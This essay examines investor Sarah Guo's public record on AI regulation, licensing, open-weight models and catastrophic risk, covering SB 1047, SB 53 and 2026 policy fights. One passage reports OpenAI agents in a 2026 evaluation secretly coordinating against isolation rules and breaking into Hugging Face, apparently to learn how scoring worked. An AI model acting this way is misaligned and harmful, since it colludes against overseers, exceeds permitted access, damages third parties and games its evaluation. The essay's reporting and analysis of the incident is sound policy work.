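# Sarah Guo on AI regulation, open models and catastrophic risk

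## Sarah Guo, Conviction and the public record

Sarah Guo is an American venture capitalist who invests in artificial intelligence. She founded the firm Conviction in 2022 and hosts the podcast *No Priors* with the investor Elad Gil. TIME's *Sarah Guo* (2026) is her entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Her views on how governments should treat AI are harder to establish than her career, because she has mostly given them in conversation and in short posts.

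After a short time at Goldman Sachs, Guo joined the venture firm Greylock Partners in 2013 and became a general partner in 2018, according to *Sarah Guo*, a conference biography from AI Engineer. A general partner helps decide which companies a fund backs and shares in its profits. Guo's own website lists about ten years as a general partner, which is closer to her whole time at the firm. She first worked on infrastructure and security there, and later also on crypto and AI.

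Conviction opened with a $100 million fund from institutions and about fifty founders and executives. Guo, writing as saranormous, announced it in the newsletter post *Launching With Conviction*. She planned to invest in what she called "Software 3.0", products that people build by steering large general-purpose models. Earlier programmers wrote code by hand or labelled data for a system to learn from. Most Software 3.0 companies need a large model that somebody else trained, which they rent through an online service or download, so a law on who may train or release models affects them too.

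The firm still had only eight staff in April 2025, when Garfinkle (2025), in *She was one of the youngest general partners in venture capital*, profiled Guo for *Fortune*. Five of its investments matter for policy:

- Mistral, a French company, trains AI models and publishes many of them for anyone to download.
- Baseten runs trained models on its servers for other companies' products.
- Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers.
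- Sierra builds conversational agents that answer businesses' customers.
- Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software.

Guo had also been an early personal investor in Inflection AI, a model developer that Reid Hoffman of Greylock and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind helped found.

### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that qualify change as new ones are released, so lawmakers who want to regulate them need a measurable proxy. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The threshold did have the advantage of exempting nearly every startup.

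An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source", though the developer may keep the training data private. Nobody can recall the parameters after release. In a 2026 open letter that the programmer Simon Willison discussed, defenders of open models argued that openness improves safety, because outsiders can find and repair flaws in a model they can inspect, and because relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and worries about human extinction, had argued the opposite in 2024, saying that a developer who releases the parameters gives up all control over the model and that a rule against misuse will not stop a terrorist or a hostile state.

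Licensing means that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. It is a strict form of precautionary regulation, which means rules that lawmakers impose before a harm has occurred because waiting for proof could be too dangerous. Much precautionary regulation is milder, and a law can require a developer to test a model and publish a safety plan without giving any official the power to refuse permission. If Guo or anyone else rejects licences, they may still accept compulsory testing.

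The argument for precaution is that some harms are too large or too lasting to repair, and the first clear proof of such a harm may be the harm itself, so the rules have to come before the proof. Critics mostly attack the last step, arguing that lawmakers without evidence don't know which safeguards work but impose their burdens immediately. In a comment under the *Open Letter* that asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, Eric Auld of the AI company Together AI wrote, "We don't yet know the appropriate safety standards for this technology." In the message that Mowshowitz reprinted, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he asked for rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

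Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI and leaves model development unregulated. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) summarizes the idea in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* as "Regulate use, not development". Someone who commits fraud with a model is liable for it, but the company that trained the model is not. This approach is attractive because courts and regulators already know what fraud is. Mowshowitz objects that a sufficiently general model can serve almost any purpose, so a ban on particular purposes comes too late once a dangerous model is in circulation. He also objects that rules on use apply to every business that deploys AI, including the small ones that a threshold of $100 million would have exempted. Only the first objection depends on models becoming that dangerous, so the second ought to trouble an investor in startups whatever she thinks about extinction.

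Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties, comparable damage or a lasting loss of human control. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons as examples in his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. A doom argument is the stronger claim that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or something close to it. Critics call people who accept such an argument "doomers". People can support a law against catastrophic risk without accepting a doom argument, because a small chance of a very large disaster can be reason enough.

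Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and it has funded and staffed much AI safety work. During the dispute over SB 1047, its name became an insult. Ron Williams, head of the software company Kindo, wrote under the *Open Letter* that the movement was a cult and that its money tainted the bill. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". It is fair to ask who paid for a bill, but the answer does not determine whether the bill would make an attack on a power grid less likely.

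### SB 1047 and the missing signature

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. They would also have had to test their models, guard against misuse and monitor the models after release, as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. This was precautionary regulation, but developers would not have needed a licence. An earlier draft came somewhat closer to licensing, since it made developers certify under penalty of perjury that a model had no hazardous capability. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* attacked that clause as impossible to satisfy before testing. Newsom vetoed the bill at the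 end of September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mainly objected that the bill judged models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Several investors had campaigned for the veto, but Guo, Gil and Conviction are not among the 228 entries on the *Open Letter*. (The Sarah on the list is Sarah Cone of Social Impact Capital.) Conviction is also not among the eight organisations that signed the letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The National Venture Capital Association asked for a veto on behalf of hundreds of firms and their portfolio companies (NVCA, 2024), but its letter does not establish what any one investor thought. No statement by Guo for or against the bill has come to light. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes the largest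 developers disclose and follow their safety protocols, as Equity's *California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53* describes.

Guo's position on SB 1047 can't be reliably inferred from the fact that she is a Silicon Valley investor who likes open models. Many such investors opposed Wiener's bill, but it split people who otherwise had a lot in common.

### What counts as Guo's view

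Guo posts on X as @saranormous, where a remark may be part of an exchange and hard to interpret without its date and the post it answers. Conviction publishes the firm's writing on its website, and Guo also publishes her letters to its investors, according to Garfinkle. *Colossus*, a publication about investing, ran a profile called "Sarah Guo's War" in July 2026. The profile quotes Guo, but its writer and editors are responsible for the narrative and the title. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, the founder of *Colossus*, interviewed her for a second time around September.

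The strongest of these sources is a direct statement, in which Guo says what she thinks in her own name. A signature on someone else's text is weaker evidence, and a hosted view, meaning something a guest says on her podcast, is weaker still. An investment is the weakest evidence of her views on policy.

The 2022 launch post is a direct statement of Guo's views, but a narrow one. Writing as saranormous, she said that better tools, cheaper computing power, more data, "more open source models" and more trained people would lead to "ten thousand experiments". She was describing what helps startups, and she plainly wanted more open models, but she did not address whether a government should ever stop the release of a dangerous one. She also listed "privacy, information integrity, national security, safety" as policy considerations and promised that Conviction would join those discussions, but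 she did not mention licences, testing or liability. The post may also be out of date. Guo told Garfinkle in 2025 that many old beliefs about markets "just don't make sense anymore" because the technology changes so much. She was talking about investing, but it would be strange to hold her to a 2022 sentence about AI policy if she has since said something different.

Signing the *Open Letter* was a public and deliberate request for a veto, but a signature alone doesn't show the signer's reasons, which varied widely. Mike Maples of the venture firm Floodgate added that California should "let things play out a bit". Zachary Kallenborn, a security researcher, thought that "AI risks are worth worry" and wanted them better described before anyone legislated. Brian Holtz, a software engineer, expected that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". The list is also imperfect. People added themselves through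 a web form, Maples appears twice, and the date at the top is 2023 although the bill reached the governor in 2024. Guo's absence from the list is weaker evidence than her presence would have been, since she may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or preferred to stay out.

The programme page of No Priors lists interviews with many founders, including a 76-minute one with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang has his own reasons for what he says about AI policy, and his company sells the chips that frontier developers train on. Guo's invitation shows that she thought him worth hearing. If she says "I agree" and repeats his point in her own words, that counts as a direct statement by Guo. Asking a friendly question or letting a claim pass doesn't count as one, since hosts often do both to keep a guest talking. Gil's views also can't be attributed to Guo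 unless she endorses them in this way, because he is an investor with opinions of his own.

Conviction's investments alone don't show whether Guo would prefer rules on developing AI or rules on using it. Mistral, in which Conviction has a stake, would lose by any law that restricted open-weight models, and so might Baseten if its customers run such models. But an investor can buy shares in a company because she expects them to rise, whatever policy she favors. Conviction has also invested in Harvey, which works with lawyers' documents, and Sierra, which talks to other companies' customers. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored sensitive data and critical decisions, and a law built on that complaint would probably weigh more on Harvey than on a laboratory that trains models. An investor who cared only about Conviction's returns would therefore have reason to fear both kinds of rules.

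## Catastrophic risk and the case for licensing frontier models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for regulation that included revocable licences for sufficiently capable models, as thezvi reported in *AI #12*. Guo and Gil discussed regulation on their podcast, No Priors, both before and after his request. Their *Listener Q&A* (2023) of 27 April has a chapter headed "Should AI Be Regulated?" and another on how regulation affects innovation, which together run about sixteen minutes. In another *Listener Q&A* on 8 June, they returned to regulation and compared AI with nuclear power. The show notes list these topics but not the hosts' answers, and the nuclear comparison could support either side of the licensing debate. Supporters can point out that nobody may run a reactor without a licence, while opponents can answer that licensing made reactors so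 slow and expensive to build that countries burned more coal instead.

No dated statement has turned up in which Guo takes a position on AI doom arguments, on licences or other precautionary rules, or on effective altruism and the safety movement linked to it, though her posts on X may well include one. It is therefore impossible to trace whether her views have changed. The podcast's topics did shift, from whether to regulate AI at all in 2023 towards national security and competition with China in 2025 and 2026.

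### Guests who talked about danger

Several early guests on No Priors discussed catastrophe, according to the show notes. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued for working on safety immediately. Jason Kelly of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks spent nine minutes on whether a lone actor with AI and a virus could threaten humanity's existence. Arthur Mensch of Mistral discussed proposed limits on computing power, then bioweapons. Reid Hoffman took the other side. The notes for his episode describe "AI doomerism" as being at a fever pitch and say he explains why governments can't regulate before anyone innovates. That wording may reflect the show's sympathies, but the notes are unsigned. All of these are guests' views, not statements by Guo. The interview with Mike Knoop of the software company Zapier, who thought it dangerous to regulate human-level AI before discovering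 its potential, could easily mislead because Gil conducted it without Guo.

Guo did interview a prominent safety researcher alone, in the No Priors episode *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence*, published on 5 March 2025. Her guest, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety and had just written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. One of its ideas is "mutually assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI.

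In the chapter list, safety work in the large laboratories and the difference between safety and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend) take up less than four of the thirty-six minutes. Nearly twenty-six minutes go to weapons, immigration, deterrence, advice for the administration and the security of computing power. No chapter is about licences. Hendrycks came to talk about a paper on national security, so the balance may be his choice as much as Guo's, and the list doesn't show whether she pressed him or agreed with him. She and Gil later included him in a compilation of their favourite conversations of 2025.

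### Jensen Huang on "doomers"

The fullest exchange about doom arguments is in No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative*, which the podcast published on 8 January 2026. The machine-made transcript has speaker numbers but no names. Speaker 2 is plainly Huang, Speaker 1 appears to be Gil, and Speaker 3 appears to be Guo, but some turns run together and short interjections can't be attributed reliably. For example, any of the three could have said "Yet the end has not come" in the middle of Huang's answer.

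Gil brought up AI doom, saying he found it odd that the people pushing AI forward were often the most pessimistic about it. He later said that many extreme predictions "don't really follow a logical chain". Huang went further, complaining that respected people had painted a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" that was hurting the industry, society and governments. According to Business Insider's report, reposted as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, Huang also thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

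He gave three main reasons for his confidence. He said that an all-purpose "God AI", which would master human language, genomes, proteins and physics, is a long way off, and that no researcher has any reasonable ability to build one. He also argued that rapid progress had made AI safer, because a product must first work as advertised to be safe, and faster investment had improved reasoning and reduced invented answers. Finally, he expected that as AI gets cheaper, millions of AI systems would monitor any single one.

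Just before the remarks on God AI, Guo raised a "counternarrative" she thought worth addressing, in which one model does everything and America must not give away that crown jewel. She then summed up Huang's answer, that the world needs a great diversity of AI applications, but she called it "your argument", as a host clarifying her guest's position. Later she came closer to a view of her own. She described the belief that a single model would absorb everything as part of an "old world view", and thought the commercial success of AI coding tools had weakened it. If she is right, many companies will make money from AI, but that has no direct bearing on whether one of their models could help someone make a weapon. She also argued that better tools would lead doctors to treat more patients, because people want far more health care than they get. This answers a fear about jobs rather than the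 argument that AI could cause extinction.

Gil asked whether the talk of doom was "just regulatory capture", an attempt by large companies to get rules that keep new competitors out. Huang said he couldn't guess anyone's motives, but thought companies should not ask governments to regulate other companies, because their intentions are "deeply conflicted". By that standard Huang is conflicted too, since Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict, and he said in the same interview that he spends a lot of time educating policymakers about open source and discussing those controls. Neither host raised this with him, and neither asked him about bioweapons in that part of the conversation.

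### The argument against licensing

The usual proposal for precautionary rules in 2023 had two parts, as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) summarised it: standards for developing and deploying models, and some mechanism to make developers comply. A licence is the strictest such mechanism. The case against it runs roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI is speculative.
2. Lawmakers who write rules before they understand the danger will regulate the wrong thing.
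3. Large companies can afford to comply and startups can't, so the rules protect incumbents.
4. Governments can punish misuse directly.

Therefore governments should not make developers ask for permission.

Guo herself does not appear to have given any of these claims as a reason to oppose licences. Huang made a version of the claim that catastrophe is speculative, and both he and Gil raised the worry about incumbents. The other claims come from critics elsewhere.

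Huang's dismissal of God AI rules out less than he suggests, because the laws in question concern much smaller disasters. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, examined the successor to SB 1047. That version of the bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dangerous capabilities it covered included expert-level help with a biological weapon, which a model could give without understanding everything else.

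The committee also quoted the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what to do when evidence is limited. The report acknowledges that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but warns that waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advance suddenly. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, though it supports compulsory testing or disclosure at least as well as it supports licences.

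The worry about regulating the wrong thing is harder to answer. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, examine licensing modelled on drug approval, in which the government requires certain experiments and makes its permission depend on them. They find reasons to think that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly. A drug has a fixed composition and its maker seeks approval for a particular disease, while users keep giving a general model new tools and purposes, so a test in June may reveal little about how the same model will behave in December. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose to avoid this problem by focusing the law mainly on large developers as organisations, rather than on individual models or their uses.

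SB 53 followed some of this advice. The July version required developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but let them decide what their plans contained. It also let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer as the technology changed. This flexibility suits a disclosure law better than a licensing law, because an official who can refuse permission needs a standard for refusing, and critics think nobody yet knows how to write a workable one.

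Lawmakers can do more about the burden on startups. The committee's amendments to SB 53 limited the law to developers with annual revenue of at least $100 million that had also trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030. Like SB 1047's cost threshold, the revenue and computing limits would exempt nearly every startup. They would also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model, and for that case the bill provided only for the attorney general to report the problem to the legislature.

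The suspicion of capture has some basis, since Altman himself asked for licences. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer published a federal framework in June 2026 that would adopt the substance of SB 53 and of similar laws in New York and Illinois, then override the states. One national rule would be convenient for a large company, but the company might also sincerely think the rule necessary, and the proposal could be good even if it is self-interested.

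a16z recommends punishing misuse directly. Mowshowitz objected that this fails to stop terrorists. The approach also assumes that a person misused the model. If a model acts against everyone's instructions, there is no misuser to punish.

Strict liability, an alternative that covers this gap, would make a developer pay for the harm its model caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Officials wouldn't need to approve releases or decide in advance which tests matter, and the developer, which knows most about its model, would have a reason to look for dangers unknown to regulators. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little more incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost a hundred times its value than one that would cost exactly its value. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the sum that insurers will cover. Strict liability therefore suits a large accident better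 than an irreversible catastrophe. No statement of Guo's view on strict liability has been found.

### A worked example

Much of the disagreement comes down to one comparison. A rule pays if

probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the rule removes × loss > cost of the rule.

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Guo's. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a licensing rule would cut the probability of one by a tenth and cost $5 billion over its lifetime, including the value of products it delays. Anna thinks the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 2%, Ben thinks it is 0.1%, and they agree about everything else.

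| Case | Probability | Share removed | Expected saving | Cost | Does the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2% | 10% | $20 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Ben | 0.1% | 10% | $1 billion | $5 billion | No |
| Anna, weaker rule | 2% | 1% | $2 billion | $5 billion | No |

The break-even probability is 0.5%, which is $5 billion divided by a tenth of $10 trillion. Anna's and Ben's estimates fall on either side of it, and neither person is being careless or callous.

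In the last row, Anna still fears a catastrophe but opposes a rule that removes only a hundredth of the probability. So someone can reject licensing while taking the danger seriously, and a person's vote on a bill is poor evidence of how they view catastrophic risk. The objections to licensing affect different parts of the calculation. The objection that the danger is speculative implies a lower probability. If licensing regulates the wrong thing, it removes a smaller share of that probability. An effective law against misuse also reduces the share, because licensing gets credit only for the risk that law would have missed. Harm to startups raises the cost.

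Critics reasonably object that, under this formula, a large enough loss will justify almost any rule. If Ben sets the loss at $1,000 trillion because he is thinking of extinction, his expected saving becomes $100 billion, twenty times the rule's cost, even though his probability is still a guess. Supporters can answer that ignoring the loss amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess and a much worse one, but that still leaves both sides without a reliable probability.

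### Two tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack appeared to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

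This is serious evidence against the view that loss of control is science fiction. Someone in Ben's position should raise his probability, though how much is debatable, because the attack was far from causing mass casualties. The attack also weakens Huang's third reason for confidence. Millions of AI monitors make people safer only if they don't cooperate with the systems they watch, and here hundreds of agents cooperated with each other against instructions.

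The incident is a weaker argument for licences than it first appears, because the agents attacked during an evaluation and a licence required only before release would not have covered that. A licence to train might have helped if it had set conditions for isolating agents under test. Reporting duties fit the case more closely. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to report, within fifteen days, a loss of control that damaged property. Liability also fits. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Under strict liability, the state would have had to prove only the damage and its cause, without showing that the safeguards were inadequate.

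The other test had begun a month before the break-in. An executive order of June 2026 set up what it called a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *What Should Be Done*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called this a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" while it was still happening. *Lawfare* reached a similar conclusion in October.

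Opponents of licensing can find much to support them in this case. The government acted without a published standard, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A developer could not have known beforehand what would satisfy the government. Supporters can reply that this happens when Congress does not write a licensing law, since a statute could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. I think the supporters have the stronger argument about secrecy, but officials could follow a clear procedure and still not know which models are dangerous.

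The episode is also mixed evidence for the claim that licensing protects incumbents. The controls directly restricted Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. But Hyperdimensional reported that only a small set of American companies could use GPT-5.6 at first, and any startup outside that set had to compete without it. A venture investor could therefore have reason to object to release controls even if none of her companies trained a frontier model.

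Guo is not known to have commented on the break-in or the release controls. No Priors published four episodes between 18 June and 9 July 2026, with guests from Intel, OpenAI, the nuclear company Valar Atomics and Booking.com. None of the titles mentions the controls, and the OpenAI guest, researcher Noam Brown, was there to discuss benchmarks.

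## Support for open models

Guo has said more about open models than about regulation, though mostly as an investor explaining how startups can compete. In her 2022 launch post for Conviction, she welcomed more open models because they would let people run more experiments. In December 2024, she and her colleague Pranav Reddy gave a talk, *The State of AI Startups in 2024*, at an event alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Guo disputed the view, common in the industry, that startups without their own large model were "GPT wrappers", thin products on top of OpenAI's technology that would never be worth much. She called this "simply untrue as a narrative", partly because startups could now choose between models: "You have price competition, you have open source."

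Reddy, not Guo, presented the slides on how good open models had become. He also showed that OpenAI's share of combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen from almost 90% to about 60% in a year. Both companies sell closed models, so the shift shows that customers will change suppliers, but it is little evidence about open models.

The later evidence is thinner. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Guo and Gil debated whether models were becoming interchangeable commodities. The notes to No Priors' *DeepSeek, Deep Research, and 2025 Predictions with Sarah and Elad* don't record who took which side. TBPN Digest (2025), a machine-written summary of a talk show, paraphrases a December 2025 interview about "neo labs", new research companies that raise $50 million to $100 million or more. In its account, their more credible plan is to start from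 open models that others have trained, so that they don't have to match the largest laboratories' spending. In April 2026 Guo joined the chief executive of Baseten on a panel about why developers of serious AI applications want more control over their models, according to the HumanX conference programme.

Guo has defended open models in her own words on grounds of competition and cost, and more loosely on grounds of experimentation. No statement has turned up in which she defends them as a way to compete with China, an argument that Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make for a16z in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. Nor has one turned up in which she accepts or rejects a limit on open models, for instance on those with dangerous capabilities.

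### Who is responsible after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, close an account, repair a fault or take the model offline. That is why Anthropic could comply when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June 2026. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept running.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, complains that proposals for AI rules too often assume one company controls distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. SB 1047's duty to monitor models after release is an example, because the developer of a closed model can inspect its own records of use, but the developer of an open model has none for copies on other people's machines.

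In an invented case, a developer called Larch trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software, teaches it to refuse requests to attack anyone, and publishes the weights. Vera, a stranger to Larch, downloads the model and removes the refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies with such requests. She posts her version under a new name. Tom downloads it and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers for two days, which Larch learns about from the news.

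| | Rule on developers | Rule on use |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | Responsible if it skipped a required test or ignored tampering it should have foreseen. Under strict liability, responsible anyway. | Not responsible |
| Vera | Probably exempt, because her small project falls below the threshold for a large developer | Responsible only if the law also forbids knowingly supplying tools for crime |
| Tom | Not covered, though he has still committed a crime | Responsible, if the police can find him |

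Larch is easy to find and can probably pay, but it lost control of the model on the day of release. Tom had full control, but he may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees some value in having "a liable party to turn to" when a model breaks into someone's system, as Hugging Face had after the July attack. If the attacking agents had run on Tom's copy of an open model, there might have been nobody for Hugging Face to contact or for California to sue.

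A rule on developers can therefore affect an open model mainly before its release. This makes the same test harder for Larch to pass than for a closed competitor. The competitor can be tested with its safeguards on, since customers can't remove them and the company can repair any that fail. Larch has to assume that somebody like Vera exists, so the test must measure what its model can do without the refusals. The heavier burden reflects a real difference in danger if the model could help to shut down hospitals, but otherwise it serves no purpose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya accordingly recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone.

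Lawmakers can fix some of the mismatch. Slater reports that open-source developers persuaded California legislators to change several recent proposals without giving up their safety goals. Persuading them took technical and legal expertise, which volunteer projects often lack.

### The wager against the largest laboratories

Guo has a large financial interest in this dispute. The *Colossus* profile of July 2026 describes her bet that the largest AI laboratories can't build every product themselves, and The AI Corner's *Sarah Guo Is Betting Nearly a Billion Dollars* explains the reasoning. Guo compares a laboratory, which sells its models' output by the token (a small piece of text), to a power company, which sells electricity by the kilowatt-hour. In 2023 she thought that fewer than ten companies had good reason to train their own large model, and that the rest should adapt existing models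 or build something else that customers want.

She expects the laboratories to leave room for these companies because of what she calls "organisational physics". A large company has only one A-team, and other teams build most of its products. A startup competing with Google's 27th priority faces a well-funded group that nobody at Google cares much about. She thinks Anthropic's A-team works on the model itself.

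Guo's firm, Conviction, has three funds worth almost $1 billion in total and owns no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. This doesn't seem to be out of hostility, since both companies were already too expensive for her fund by 2023 and she has said she would happily take Anthropic stock at the market price.

Open models matter to the wager because a startup's supplier can become its competitor. OpenAI invested in Harvey in 2022, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell legal tools of their own. If Harvey could rent a good model only from those two companies, they could charge it more, but an open model gives it an alternative.

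Baseten's interest is more direct, because it charges companies for running the models they choose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the strategy of "commoditizing a complement", which means making something customers need alongside a product cheap so that they buy more of the product. Free models are a complement to Baseten's service. Fortune (2025) put Baseten's value at $825 million. According to The AI Corner, it was worth $5 billion in January 2026 and $13 billion five months later, after laboratories raised their prices and customers looked for alternatives. A restriction on open weights would also affect Mistral's own releases.

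Application companies gain from lower costs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Suppose a startup charges a customer $100 a month and spends $40 of it on a closed model. An open model at 60% of the price would cost $24, leaving the startup $76 instead of $60. The startup may get a discount even if it never switches, because its supplier knows it could.

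But it may not keep the $16. Guo expects AI companies without something unique to end up charging little more than their computing costs, with most of the benefit going to customers. If she is right, cheap models are a safer gain for Baseten than for an ordinary application startup. They also wouldn't help the wager succeed if the laboratories manage to automate programming, as they are trying to do. Even a laboratory's 27th priority might then get a good product, and a cheaper model would lower a startup's costs without giving customers a reason to choose the startup.

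These investments give Guo a strong motive to favour open models, and could naturally lead her to notice their benefits before their dangers. But she may have invested in these companies because she already believed in open models. She backed Baseten in 2019 and her earliest statement found on the subject is from 2022, so the dates don't show whether she already held that view when she invested.

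Guo's motive also does not affect whether open models increase competition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that they do, at least for some uses, and his agreement is better evidence because he has the opposite interest. Guo's interest would matter more if she were asking people to trust her judgment that open models are safe, but she is not known to have done so.

### The July 2026 letter

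By the summer of 2026, federal restrictions on open models had become a real possibility. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned in June that the government might ban them "inadvertently or intentionally". Then Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration considered action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

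The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter's first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Mistral but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google joined within days. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories.

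The letter makes an economic case that Guo would probably recognise. It argues that open models let startups build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. It calls on the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying.

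The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outsiders can find and repair weaknesses. This is more convincing for software than for biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can often send out a repair within days.

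They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with their own concession. If the first demonstrated harm comes from a model that anyone can download, regulators can't recall it, though they can restrict the next model.

Three companies backed by Guo's firm, Conviction, signed the letter, namely Baseten, Cognition and Mistral. Conviction, Harvey and Sierra are not on Microsoft's list of signatories, although other venture firms are, including General Catalyst and Emergence Capital. The list contains only organisations, so Guo could not have signed as an individual. Conviction's absence is weak evidence that she disagrees with the letter, especially since three of its companies signed, but their signatures don't show that she agrees with it.

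### Anthropic's answer

Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would achieve little, because those who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights are public. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

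To address misuse, he proposes mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. He rejects the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while defending a population against it could take years.

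Critics replied that this would amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic would still outlaw what makes such models valuable, and noted that the company has never released an open-weight model. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had already warned of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's interest, like Guo's, is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it.

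The critics have a point that the tests would be harder for open models to pass. If Larch's model must pass without its refusals, it will fail whenever the underlying ability is dangerous, while a closed model with the same ability may pass. Whether this amounts to a ban depends on what happens after a failure, which Amodei's post doesn't specify. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls his statement ambiguous. If officials only publish the results, developers can still release their models. If officials can block a release, the test becomes a licensing requirement that would effectively ban some capable open models.

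How many models would fail probably depends on which danger is being tested. A tool for lawyers doesn't need advanced virology, so a developer might leave that knowledge out and lose few customers. Hacking ability is harder to leave out, because a model that is good at repairing software will often be good at finding ways to break into it. A strict cyber test could therefore block the models that coding startups most want. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and wants to use tests to determine how dangerous they are.

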